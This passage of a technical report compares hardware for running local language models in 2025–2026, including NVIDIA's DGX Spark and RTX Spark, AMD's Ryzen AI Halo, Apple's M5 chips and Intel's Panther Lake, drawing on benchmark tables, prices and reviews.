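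Long conversations also slow decode, by about as much as expected from the size of the KV cache. At 32,768 tokens, running gpt-oss-120b means reading 1.2 GB of cache for each new token on top of about 3.5 GB of weights, which should reduce its speed by a quarter. In the February tests Dilmegani reports, the DGX Spark slowed from 58.7 to 42.8 tokens a second, a drop of 27%.

Two sources report a much steeper fall on Apple's machines, from 34 tokens a second to 6. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* takes the figures from a YouTube test of gpt-oss-120b in Ollama on a "Mac Studio Max". Dilmegani's 2025 article gives the same figures as a weakness of the M3 Ultra, a different chip. Reading the cache can't explain a drop that large, because even at the model's maximum context length the cache only about doubles the data read per token. The Mac may have run out of memory.

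On gpt-oss-120b, the M3 Ultra generates 70.8 tokens a second, according to Dilmegani, while the DGX Spark generates 52.9 after Gerganov's fix. That saves the M3 Ultra 2.4 seconds on a 500-token answer. But if it processes prompts at a third of the DGX Spark's speed, which the M2 Ultra's results make plausible, the DGX Spark would finish such an answer first when the prompt is longer than roughly 2,000 tokens.

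EXO Labs, which makes software for running one model across several computers, used a DGX Spark to process the prompt and a Mac Studio to generate the answer. Dilmegani reports a 2.8-fold speedup. Prompt length matters less when comparing the DGX Spark with the RTX 5090, because the RTX 5090 is about four times as fast in both phases on gpt-oss-20b. It stays ahead until the model or its conversation no longer fits in its 32 GB of memory.

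## 2026: NVIDIA enters the Windows PC market with RTX Spark

On 1 June 2026 NVIDIA announced RTX Spark, which puts a chip nearly identical to the DGX Spark's into Windows laptops and small desktops. The first of them went on sale on 16 October. Timm points out in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* that until then, a Windows user who wanted an NVIDIA graphics processor had to pair it with an AMD or Intel CPU.

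### Why personal agents changed the sales argument

In 2024 Microsoft marketed Copilot+ PCs on features such as translated captions, but few people bought a computer for those. Two years later Microsoft and NVIDIA promoted personal agents as the reason to buy a PC. NVIDIA (2026) named two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and promised that their new Windows apps would carry out tasks across several programs, write code and search the user's files.

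Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they send the model a long prompt at every step and may run for hundreds of steps over several hours. A cloud service that charges by the token bills for all of this, though usually at a discount for text it has already processed. Someone who runs the model on a PC pays only for the machine and electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promises "unmetered intelligence" in NVIDIA's release.

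Slow hardware also matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. Based on the forum developer's measurements, a DGX Spark running gpt-oss-120b takes about 14 seconds to read 2,000 new tokens and write 500. At that speed, it can complete about 250 such steps an hour, or 2,000 in an eight-hour night.

Privacy is the other argument for running agents locally. An agent that uses a cloud model sends the provider whatever it reads, which can include email, contracts and medical letters. A local model keeps that data on the PC, although the agent can still delete the wrong folder or send a file to a stranger. NVIDIA concedes that security worries have limited the use of agents on people's main computers. It aims to address them with OpenShell, a program that restricts what an agent may do, and new security functions in Windows. OpenShell can also disguise personal details in queries to cloud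 models, so NVIDIA evidently expects agents on these PCs to keep using datacentres for some of their work.

The popularity of agents is weak evidence of demand for powerful PCs, because the agent program is light and any laptop can run it while the model runs in the cloud. NVIDIA cites "record-breaking numbers" for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent on GitHub, where developers share code, and on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter passes requests to models that other companies host, so its figures mostly count tokens that datacentres generated.

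The remaining evidence is indirect. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* reports that AI developers flocked to the MacBook Pro because of Apple's chips. The same site reported that, according to ASUS, demand for RTX Spark laptops was much higher than expected, but ASUS sells those laptops, and people also buy them to edit video. Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, found the machine the best excuse yet to try local models, but was not won over by agents and couldn't justify spending nearly $6,000 just to run OpenClaw. None of this shows how many people bought a computer because of an agent, so the demand is plausible among developers but unproven among other buyers.

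### The chip and what NVIDIA claimed for it

The chip's codename is N1X. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026), it has 70 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, one holding a Blackwell graphics processor with 6,144 cores and the other a 20-core Arm CPU that NVIDIA designed with MediaTek. A 600 GB/s link joins the two processors, and they share up to 128 GB of memory. NVIDIA told StorageReview that the full version was "based on the same system" as the DGX Spark.

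Unlike the DGX Spark, the laptops lack the fast network adapter that lets owners join two units together. They also use less power. NVIDIA gave a range from single-digit watts to roughly 80 W for the largest configurations, compared with 140 W for the chip in a DGX Spark. The lower power limit should slow prefill more than decode.

RTX Spark has slightly more memory bandwidth than the DGX Spark, at 300 GB/s compared with 273. This raises the maximum generation speed from 7 to 7.5 tokens a second for a dense 70-billion-parameter model, and from 55 to 60 for gpt-oss-120b. The bandwidth is 17% higher than Strix Halo's but well below that of the top MacBook Pros, which already had about twice Strix Halo's bandwidth at the start of 2025. Like the DGX Spark, RTX Spark therefore processes prompts quickly but generates text at a moderate speed. In a statement for NVIDIA's release, llama.cpp's creator,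 Gerganov, praised the laptops for "multiplying the amount of context processing", which refers to prompt processing, or prefill.

NVIDIA advertised "1 petaflop" for the RTX Spark, as it had for the DGX Spark, which has the same number of graphics cores. On both, this is a theoretical figure for 4-bit calculations.

NVIDIA says RTX Spark can run models with 120 billion parameters and a context of up to 1 million tokens. It didn't name a model, but one built like gpt-oss-120b can serve as a stand-in, with the context extended beyond that model's limit of 131,072 tokens. At 37 kilobytes a token, the KV cache would take 37 GB at 1 million tokens. The weights take another 65 GB, for a total of about 102 GB. A 128 GB machine therefore has enough memory, provided Windows lets the graphics processor use that much.

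At 2,444 tokens a second, the best rate llama.cpp had reached on a DGX Spark by February 2026, reading 1 million tokens would take nearly 7 minutes. The actual wait would be much longer because reading slows as the conversation grows. The chip would then have to read the whole cache for each new token, which limits writing to about 7 tokens a second. A model designed for long contexts could run faster by keeping a smaller cache.

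Windows did need changes. On Strix Halo machines, it lets the graphics processor use at most 96 of the 128 GB of memory, too little for the example above. In *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), Microsoft promises a "higher, smarter limit" but gives no number. It also promises larger memory pages, which cut the time a processor spends looking up addresses.

### Cheaper versions, and what they leave out

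The N1X comes in two versions, one with 20 CPU cores and 6,144 graphics cores, the other with 18 CPU cores and 5,120 graphics cores. NVIDIA told StorageReview that memory across the family would range from 16 to 128 GB. It also showed a smaller chip, the N1, rated at 400 teraflops, 40% of the N1X's rating.

The cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra costs $2,599.99, with the lesser chip, 24 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*. HP's Omnibook Ultra 16 starts at $3,199 with 32 GB of memory (Killian, 2026, *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*). Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices for machines with 128 GB at the makers' own US stores on 28 November.

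| Machine | Memory | Price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, cheapest | 24 GB | $2,599.99 | $108 |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16, cheapest | 32 GB | $3,199 | $100 |
| Cheapest Strix Halo machine | 128 GB | $3,499.99 | $27 |
| Cheapest RTX Spark machine with 128 GB | 128 GB | $5,999.99 | $47 |
| Cheapest machine in stock with the DGX Spark's GB10 chip | 128 GB | $7,901 | $62 |

The price per gigabyte shows how poorly the two cheapest laptops suit the purpose NVIDIA advertised, although the comparison is unfair because their prices also cover a screen, a keyboard and a processor. A 120-billion-parameter model needs about 65 GB of memory, and a 24 GB laptop has to hold Windows and the user's programs as well as the model. It can run models of up to about 25 billion parameters at 4 bits, which a good graphics card can also run. Barr's review machine, with 128 GB and the full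 chip, cost nearly $6,000.

With 128 GB of memory, an RTX Spark PC costs $2,500 more than a Strix Halo PC. It has 17% more memory bandwidth and runs NVIDIA's software. If the DGX Spark is a guide, the RTX Spark also processes prompts two to four times as fast, which matters mainly to people who run agents.

RTX Spark is also $1,900 cheaper than the GB10 machines, which use nearly the same chip. Timm notes that memory prices had made those machines so expensive that NVIDIA introduced a 64 GB version. ASUS sold its own 128 GB GB10 machine for $5,999, but Voltgrid News found it sold out.

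Microsoft announced in May that RTX Spark PCs would join the Copilot+ category, with "powerful NPUs" in addition to the graphics processor. NVIDIA's release doesn't mention an NPU. The chip therefore met the definition NVIDIA had criticised in 2024, but Microsoft had already dropped the Copilot+ name from new Surface computers, so the label was no longer much of a selling point.

### How fast the machines run a local model

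Reviewers agreed that RTX Spark is good at local AI. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, listed "Leading AI Performance" among its strengths. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* praised its local AI performance, and Killian called local AI performance on the HP laptop excellent.

The most useful speed measurements come from StorageReview's tests of four small desktops, collected in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). All four ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense open-weight model, in llama.cpp with the same 4-bit format. The bandwidth given for the two RTX Spark machines is that of the full chip.

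| Machine | Chip or card | Bandwidth | One request (tokens/s) | Eight requests, total (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C, $3,999.99 | Intel Arc Pro B70 graphics card | 608 GB/s | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | GB10, as in the DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 11.0 | 35.3 |

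The model takes up about 16.5 GB in this format, so bandwidth limits the RTX Spark machines to 18 tokens a second. They reached about 72% of that, slightly more than the two-thirds typical of dense models on the DGX Spark. The Corsair reached only 54% of its limit of 37 tokens a second but was still 50% faster than the ASUS, and it costs less. The graphics card is the better choice for running one 27-billion-parameter model quickly.

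With eight requests at once, the RTX Spark machines overtook the Corsair, tripling their total output while the Corsair's rose only 1.8-fold. Batching would suit someone whose agent splits a job among several helpers, although each of the eight requests then gets just 5 tokens a second.

The results in the table are not strictly comparable. The Dell and the Corsair ran Linux and read prompts of 8,192 tokens. The ASUS and MSI machines ran Windows, and StorageReview's reviews don't give their prompt lengths. If those prompts were shorter, that could explain part of their 19% lead over the Dell, since their memory is only 10% faster. The small gap between the ASUS and the MSI is more reliable because both ran the same Windows test.

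StorageReview predicted in June that identical chips would perform differently in different machines. DGX Sparks from different makers had performed almost alike because they all used NVIDIA's design and power limit. But each RTX Spark maker picks its own cooling, and a 14 mm laptop can't shed as much heat as a desktop. In *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, Bithrey (2026) supports this prediction for graphics, reporting that the ASUS desktop was faster than any laptop version. For an agent that reads long prompts, the desktop is probably the better buy.

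### Battery life, CPU speed and games

Microsoft and NVIDIA promised "all-day battery life". Microsoft based the claim on internal tests of pre-release machines, according to its footnote. NVIDIA told StorageReview that all-day use meant office work and browsing, and that games or heavy AI work would drain any laptop in 45 minutes to an hour.

MSI's RTX Spark laptop has a 99.9 watt-hour battery, which a chip drawing 80 W would empty in 75 minutes, before counting the screen. The battery would last longer if an agent spent much of its time waiting for web pages, but keeping a large model busy for hours requires wall power. The case for agents that work overnight therefore applies to desktops and plugged-in laptops.

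Reviewers disagree about battery life in ordinary use, even for the same laptop. Barr found that the Surface Laptop Ultra could handle a work day and kept its speed when unplugged. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, called its battery life mediocre, and TechRadar called it drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's. These can all be true, because a laptop can last a work day and still run out much sooner than a MacBook Pro.

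The CPU drew the most consistent criticism. Chiappetta found good results when many cores worked together but low single-thread scores, which measure the speed of one core. Hellard agreed, and Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* ranked Apple's CPU ahead. Single-core speed determines how quickly a web page or spreadsheet responds, which fits Killian's complaint of underwhelming performance in web and office programs. It hardly affects how fast a model generates text, because the graphics processor does that work. But an agent also opens browsers, searches folders and compiles code, which all run on the CPU.

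Windows programs for Intel and AMD chips use x86 instructions, which an Arm chip can't execute directly. Microsoft's Prism emulator, which the company tuned for RTX Spark, translates them. Barr found that some demanding programs, especially games, still took longer to load than on an x86 PC, even after the first run.

Anti-cheat software is a separate obstacle. Many online games install a driver to catch cheaters. Prism can't translate drivers, so each anti-cheat maker has to supply an Arm version. Microsoft lists Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye among the products that have one, and Riot Games has promised *League of Legends* and *VALORANT* for the platform. Chiappetta still found some incompatibility at launch.

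NVIDIA said the graphics processor was in the same class as its RTX 5070 laptop card and promised over 100 frames a second in big-budget games at 1440p with its DLSS software. Tom's Hardware, however, concluded that gaming wasn't one of the chip's strengths. Reviewers disagreed more about how its graphics compare with Apple's. Chiappetta rated them as class-leading and Tom's Guide was just as enthusiastic, but Barr found the MacBook Pro with an M5 Max faster in both graphics and CPU work. The M5 Max is one of Apple's largest laptop chips, so the result may depend on which Mac a reviewer chose.

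### Whether the price is worth it

Several reviewers who liked the machines couldn't recommend them to most people. TechRadar called the Surface Laptop Ultra "a difficult laptop to recommend" and a waste of money for anyone except creative professionals who need strong graphics and use a lot of local AI. Apple's 14-inch MacBook Pro costs $300 more, at $2,899, but TechRadar thought it was better value because it has twice the storage and a better screen. Hardawar (2026), in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, considered Microsoft's laptop the most powerful Surface yet but still behind Apple.

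Killian tested a $6,229 configuration of the HP and found the price hard to justify for anything but local AI. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks* called the desktop brilliant but the "AI tax" optional for nearly everyone. Barr was the most favourable, writing that the Surface could be a favourite laptop of the year at any price.

The reviewers' verdicts depend mainly on whether the buyer will run large models. Buyers who won't are paying for memory and computing power they don't use, in a laptop that is slower than a Mac at everyday work. The small group who do run them get a real advantage, because RTX Spark laptops are the only Windows laptops that combine 128 GB of memory with NVIDIA's software.

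### DGX Station for Windows

On the same day, NVIDIA announced a Windows version of the DGX Station, its largest desktop computer. It uses the GB300, which combines a datacentre-class Blackwell Ultra graphics processor with a 72-core Arm server CPU. The machine has up to 748 GB of memory and is rated at 20 petaflops at 4-bit precision, 20 times the figure for RTX Spark. NVIDIA (2026) said it would be available from six manufacturers in the last quarter of the year and could run models with up to 1 trillion parameters and hundreds of agents at once.

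A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 500 GB, so it fits in the 748 GB of memory. But that total combines the graphics processor's fast HBM with the CPU's slower memory, and no Blackwell chip has 500 GB of HBM. Part of the model would have to stay in the slower memory, and the model's speed would depend heavily on how the software divided it between the two.

NVIDIA argues that large companies do their heavy AI work on Linux in datacentres while nearly all their staff work in Windows. With Windows on a DGX Station, an agent could use the company's ordinary programs directly, and the IT department could manage the machine like any other PC. StorageReview, which had used a DGX Station, argued that its buyers are serious AI developers with little need for Windows, and doubted that Microsoft could make good use of the hardware. The machine's GB300 chip also lacks the ray-tracing units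 that many of NVIDIA's own design programs rely on, so a designer would need a second graphics card.

### Why a datacentre company wants to sell PC chips

NVIDIA earns most of its money from datacentre chips, and its PC chips compete with them for some of the same engineers, memory and factory capacity. Its founder, Jensen Huang, said NVIDIA entered the market because agents are reinventing the PC, and people will ask for work to be done instead of launching programs. If he is right, PCs will need the kind of processor NVIDIA makes, and the company would rather not leave that market to others. His explanation seems sincere, though any company selling such a chip would have reason to say the same.

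NVIDIA also had more ordinary reasons to enter the market, one being that the chip was cheap to develop for a new PC processor because the company already had the GB10. Timm stresses that the design dates from 2025. Selling the chip in Windows PCs spreads the cost over more machines. It also gives NVIDIA its own laptop chip when AMD and Intel both sell chips with capable built-in graphics.

Attracting developers is probably worth more to NVIDIA than the laptop sales. Windows Central reports that NVIDIA wants to win back AI developers who moved to the MacBook Pro. Developers who work on a Mac write for Apple's software and may never learn NVIDIA's, which threatens NVIDIA's datacentre sales in the long run. NVIDIA makes the link to datacentres explicit with the DGX Station, which it describes as a place to build agents before moving them to a datacentre.

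StorageReview says that software for a new chip often lags the hardware by years, and that a desktop version gives developers a head start before datacentres install the chip. For this reason, it thought the DGX Station was a clever idea when NVIDIA announced it in 2025, but a year late by the time it came to Windows.

It is uncertain whether Windows users will adopt RTX Spark. Windows on Arm attracted few buyers when Qualcomm was almost its only chip supplier. When StorageReview asked why it would succeed now, NVIDIA said, in effect, that everyone was finally fully committed to it. StorageReview said it had heard more or less the same thing last time. NVIDIA does have advantages that Qualcomm lacked, above all graphics software that creative programs already use. Adobe is rebuilding Photoshop and Premiere for RTX Spark and promises up to double the speed.

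Huang also promised a laptop, a desktop and a workstation for every future generation of NVIDIA's architecture. That commitment matters to software makers, who are slow to adapt their programs to a chip that might have no successor. NVIDIA had already fallen behind the schedule this implies. Its next datacentre generation, Vera Rubin, was in full production by June 2026, but RTX Spark went on sale four months later with the previous generation's graphics design. Developers can still use RTX Spark to write programs for NVIDIA's datacentre chips, but not to try the latest chips' new features.

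## 2026: the rival chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Qualcomm

All four of NVIDIA's rivals released new PC chips in the year RTX Spark went on sale. Apple made the biggest improvements for local AI, speeding up both arithmetic and memory. AMD mainly added memory capacity, Intel strengthened the graphics processor in thin laptops, and Qualcomm raised its NPU's rating by more than three-quarters.

### AMD: a developer machine and 192 GB of memory

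When AMD launched Strix Halo in 2025, it sold the chip and left the computers to PC makers. In June 2026 it released a small desktop for AI developers under its own brand, the Ryzen AI Halo, with the same Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip and 128 GB of memory. *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives its price as $3,999, compared with $4,679 for a DGX Spark. In 2025 Framework had charged half AMD's price for a desktop with the same chip and memory, though without storage or an operating system.

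In October AMD replaced the chip in its Ryzen AI Halo with the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495, the top model of the Ryzen AI Max 400 series, codenamed Gorgon Halo. The new version has 192 GB of memory and starts at $7,299 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*). AMD showed the chip a few days before the expected launch of RTX Spark. Tom's Guide called this a preemptive strike in *AMD just flaunted its own 192GB monster chip*.

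Apart from its memory, the 495 differs little from the 395. It has the same 16 Zen 5 CPU cores, 40 graphics units and 256-bit memory bus. The memory runs at 8,533 million transfers a second instead of 8,000, which raises the bandwidth from 256 to 273 GB/s, the same as the DGX Spark's. HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkoztak az AMD Ryzen AI Max+ processzorok* (2026) lists a graphics clock of 3.0 GHz (up from 2.9), an NPU rating of 55 TOPS (up from 50) and an 11.8% lead over the 395 in a gaming benchmark. These changes do little for prefill, where the DGX Spark was two to four times as fast as a 395 running AMD's own software.

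AMD says the 192 GB machine runs models of up to 300 billion parameters (Eng, 2026, *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo*). At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes 150 GB. GMKtec, a Chinese maker of small PCs, lets owners of its 495 machine assign up to 160 GB to the graphics processor, which leaves about 10 GB for the KV cache. Most 4-bit files also contain scaling factors, which bring the model to about 159 GB and leave almost no room for the cache. A dense model of that size would generate fewer than 2 tokens a second, so only mixture-of-experts models are useful at this size.

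Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) summarises ServeTheHome's tests of the GMKtec machine at the end of November. ServeTheHome ran two Qwen models in llama.cpp on Linux, with 1 to 32 simultaneous users. On the dense Qwen3.8 27B, the 495 beat GMKtec's 395 machine, and its lead grew with more users, but an ASRock computer with the older chip nearly matched it. The two 395 machines therefore differed about as much as the two chip generations did, which suggests that cooling and power limits matter as much as the newer chip. On a mixture-of-experts model with many users, the 495 and the ASRock machine tied. ServeTheHome saw little reason to upgrade from a fast 395 computer, but said its figures were baselines that would probably improve.

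Another result fits the bandwidth rule. HardverFokusz.hu reports 20.1 tokens a second on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters. If the test used a 4-bit copy, the chip would read 9 to 10 GB from memory for each token, and bandwidth would limit it to just under 30 tokens a second. The chip would then have reached about two-thirds of that limit, as the DGX Spark does with dense models.

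The extra memory is expensive. On 1 December, GMKtec charged $6,799 for the 192 GB machine and $3,649.99 for its 128 GB machine with the 395 and the same 2 TB of storage, so the last 64 GB and the newer chip cost $3,149, or $49 per added gigabyte. A rival 495 machine, the MS-S1 MAX-P495, cost $7,399 (TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026)). Beelink sold the 495 with only 128 GB for $4,799, according to Voltgrid News. That is a poor deal for running language models, because it costs about $1,150 more than GMKtec's 395 machine for 7% more bandwidth. ServeTheHome defended the 192 GB price by pointing out that three 64 GB server memory modules would cost $8,400 to $9,000.

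AMD is marketing the new machine for running agents. In the statement Lilly quotes, AMD says that agents need a fast CPU to coordinate tools and "enough memory to keep models, applications, and working data available at once". The emphasis on the CPU suits AMD, because reviewers criticised the single-core speed of RTX Spark.

AMD also sells the Instinct line of datacentre accelerators, and it calls the Ryzen AI Halo a developer platform. This moves it closer to NVIDIA's approach with the DGX Spark, since AMD did not link Strix Halo to its datacentre chips at launch. The link is looser than NVIDIA's because the 495 and the Instinct chips still use different graphics designs.

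### Apple: matrix units in the graphics cores

Before 2026, Apple's large chips had plenty of memory bandwidth but were slow at processing prompts. Tom's Hardware (2026) measured both on a Mac Studio with the M4 Max, the generation before the M5. The M4 Max has about twice the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, and it generated 27% to 82% more tokens per second in llama.cpp, depending on the model.

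Tom's Hardware then gave gpt-oss-120b a 2,048-token prompt on top of 32,768 tokens of earlier conversation and had it generate 1,024 tokens. The GB10 generated text more slowly but processed the prompt so much faster that it finished well ahead and used less energy in total. The M4 Max used less energy than Strix Halo. The GB10 also kept a large lead in image generation, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed.

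Apple's M5 generation, which began with the base M5 in October 2025, adds a matrix multiplication unit to each graphics core. Apple calls these units Neural Accelerators. They are separate from the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU, which the M5 chips also have. Without a matrix unit, a graphics core multiplies matrices on its general arithmetic units, which take a few numbers at a time from the core's registers, multiply and add them, and write the running totals back. A matrix unit takes in two small blocks of numbers and returns their whole product, so it uses each number many times without fetching it again. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores do the same job.

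On the base M5, Apple measured a three- to fourfold gain in prefill and only a small one in decode. Apple claims that the M5 Max has up to 3.9 times the AI performance of the previous generation, and that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the "peak AI compute" of the M3 Ultra (Evans, 2026, *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra*). Peak compute measures the speed of arithmetic, so the M5 Ultra should show that gain in prefill and image generation and a much smaller one in decode.

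Independent evidence supports the prefill gain. RigBase, a website that collects speeds measured on home hardware, lists five results for the M5 family, all from the Mac program oMLX.

| Chip and memory | Model and format | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Peak memory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Pro, 20 graphics cores, 64 GB | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 6-bit | 2,777 | 85 | 33 to 37 GB |
| M5 Max, 40 cores, 48 GB | Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B, 4-bit | 6,200 | 177 | 25 GB |
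| M5 Ultra, 64 cores, 256 GB | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit | 4,100 | 96.5 | 156 GB |
| M5 Ultra, 64 cores, 256 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2-bit | 2,000 | 28 to 114 | 194 GB |
| M5 Ultra, 80 cores, 256 GB | Hy4 Flash, 4-bit | 2,600 | 52 to 56 | 131 GB |

RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026) reports that the M5 Max read 6,200 tokens a second. The "A3B" in the model's name means that about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. At two operations per parameter, that speed requires at least 37 trillion useful operations a second. The graphics processor of the M2 Ultra, a much larger chip from 2023, has a theoretical peak of 27 trillion. The M5 Max could hardly have reached 37 trillion on its ordinary arithmetic units, so its Neural Accelerators must be doing most of the computation.

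The same calculation for a DGX Spark reading gpt-oss-120b at 2,444 tokens a second gives about 25 trillion. The models and prompt lengths differ, so this doesn't prove that the M5 Max reads faster than the DGX Spark, but it shows that Apple's old disadvantage has largely gone. The RigBase result for the M5 Pro is consistent with this, since the chip has half the M5 Max's graphics cores and reached a little under half its prefill speed.

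The decode speeds in the table are less useful for comparison. All five runs used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which an extra part of the model itself makes the guesses. They also measured speed on program code, which is easier to guess than ordinary prose. LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) lists a published speed of 118 tokens a second for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B on an M5 Max. The 177 for a different model of the same size is 50% higher, and speculative decoding could easily explain the difference. Context length also matters, and the wide range that RigBase gives for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash covers contexts from about 1,000 to 195,000 tokens.

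These speeds may come with a loss of accuracy. According to RigBase, the Mac reached 4,100 tokens a second in prefill while rounding the values that flow through the model to 8 bits. The same technique made models noticeably worse at predicting text on phone NPUs. The DeepSeek model ran at 2 bits, which Javat and Kazakov consider risky.

### The M5 Ultra and the Mac Studio

Apple began selling the Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra chips on 22 September 2026. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists up to 128 GB of memory at up to 614 GB/s for the M5 Max, and up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB/s for the M5 Ultra. The M5 Ultra has about 50% more bandwidth than the M3 Ultra, which raises the maximum speed for the dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits from 20 to about 30 tokens a second, more than four times the maximum on a DGX Spark. An RTX 5090 still has about 50% more bandwidth than the M5 Ultra, but only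 32 GB of memory.

The three models that owners ran on the M5 Ultra needed 131, 156 and 194 GB, so none fits on an RTX Spark PC or a single DGX Spark at those settings. AMD's 192 GB machine could hold two of them, but its memory is less than a quarter as fast as the M5 Ultra's. For models between about 130 and 250 GB, the Mac had no close competitor among PCs at the end of 2026.

Reviewers liked the M5 Ultra Mac Studio. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found that it outpaced the DGX Spark and praised its memory speed for local models. For *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) spent four days comparing a 256 GB model with an M3 Ultra and a gaming PC with an RTX 5090. Viticci reports that agents started answering sooner than on the M3 Ultra and did not become extremely slow as their sessions grew, as expected from faster prefill. The RTX 5090 was still faster, but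 Viticci preferred the Mac because the PC was large, hot and noisy. Viticci moved two personal assistants entirely to a model running on the Mac and used other local models for tasks assigned by a cloud model, GPT-6 Astra.

Viticci also acknowledges that cloud models are better and often faster, and that the price of the Mac would pay for Anthropic's most expensive subscription for several years. Apple's chief hardware officer, Johny Srouji, therefore seems generous in saying that the machine runs "frontier-class models". In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* concluded that larger models need specially chosen settings while Apple's MLX software matures.

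The Mac Studio starts at $2,499 with the M5 Max and $5,499 with the M5 Ultra, which is $1,500 more than the M3 Ultra's starting price in 2025. Tom's Hardware's test machine, with the top M5 Ultra, 256 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage, cost $12,299, or $48 per gigabyte of memory. In 2025 Apple sold an M3 Ultra with 512 GB of memory, though less storage, for $9,499. Apple had announced a 512 GB M5 Ultra, but it wasn't yet on sale when the reviews appeared. Dent (2026) judged in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* that the M5 Ultra, at $11,299, was worth its premium over the M5 Max only for select buyers.

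### What Apple gains from having no datacentre chips to sell

Apple runs its own chips in the servers behind its assistant features, but it is the only one of the five makers that doesn't sell datacentre accelerators. The other four have a chance to sell more chips when a developer's project outgrows a PC and moves to a datacentre, while Apple gains only if the work stays on the Mac.

Apple has a reason to offer as much memory as buyers will pay for, because it earns a good margin on memory and has no workstation card whose sales would suffer. If NVIDIA put 96 GB on a gaming card, some customers would stop buying its far more expensive 96 GB workstation card. Tom's Hardware lists the cost of memory and storage upgrades among the Mac Studio's few faults. Apple also lets owners connect several Mac Studios with Thunderbolt cables to run one model. It leases Macs for 24 or 36 months, so buyers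 can compare a monthly payment with a cloud bill.

Developers who tune a program for a Mac's graphics processor have to tune it again for whatever chips the datacentre uses, usually NVIDIA's. This disadvantage can outweigh the Mac's faster memory for people who build AI services for a living, but it matters much less to someone who just wants to run an agent at home.

Apple has begun its next generation with its base chip, the M6, which was on sale in the Mac mini by 26 September, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX Spark vs Apple M6*. The article argues that no company should worry more about RTX Spark than Apple, but the two chips serve different buyers. Apple's base chips from the M1 to the M5 all had 128-bit memory buses, half as wide as RTX Spark's. If the M6 is the same, it will suit small models, and the M5 Max is the Apple chip to compare with RTX Spark. The M5 Max and RTX Spark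 both support up to 128 GB of memory, but the M5 Max has twice the memory bandwidth.

### Intel: better laptop graphics and a deal with NVIDIA

Intel launched the Core Ultra Series 3, codenamed Panther Lake, in January 2026. Intel rates its NPU at 50 TOPS, slightly more than the 48 of the 2024 generation, and its largest graphics processor at 120 TOPS, up from 18 in the first Core Ultra. Including the CPU, Intel advertises 180 TOPS for the whole chip. Panther Lake supports up to 96 GB of LPDDR5X memory on a 128-bit bus, with a bandwidth of about 154 GB/s.

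The best Panther Lake chip has roughly half the computing speed of a DGX Spark and slightly more than half its memory bandwidth, which is respectable for a thin laptop. The Spark manages about 250 TOPS at 8 bits and 273 GB/s. A Panther Lake machine with 96 GB could hold gpt-oss-120b and generate at most 31 tokens a second, but most laptops come with far less memory. Dell's XPS 14, one of the first Panther Lake laptops, started at about $2,050.

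For models that fit on a graphics card, Intel has a stronger product. The Arc Pro B70, a workstation card with 32 GB of memory at 608 GB/s, launched at $949. A Corsair desktop with this card beat the RTX Spark machines on Qwen3.8 27B with a single user. In the most closely matched test, with 8,192-token prompts on Linux, the Corsair generated 19.8 tokens a second, compared with 11.2 for a 128 GB Dell with NVIDIA's GB10, according to Voltgrid News. The Intel card has 2.2 times the GB10's bandwidth but was only 1.8 times as fast, so Intel's software could probably be improved.

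Later in 2026 Intel released the Arc G3 chips for handheld gaming devices. It had told investors that Nova Lake, its next main PC design, would arrive at the end of the year.

In September 2025 NVIDIA agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares at $23.28 each, about 4% of the company, and it completed the purchase that December. The two companies also agreed to develop products together. Intel will make x86 server CPUs to NVIDIA's specification, which NVIDIA will build into its AI systems. For PCs, Intel will make x86 SoCs that include an NVIDIA RTX graphics chiplet, joined to the CPU by NVIDIA's fast link. The investment was small for NVIDIA, which had net income of $31.9 billion in one quarter that autumn (Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*).

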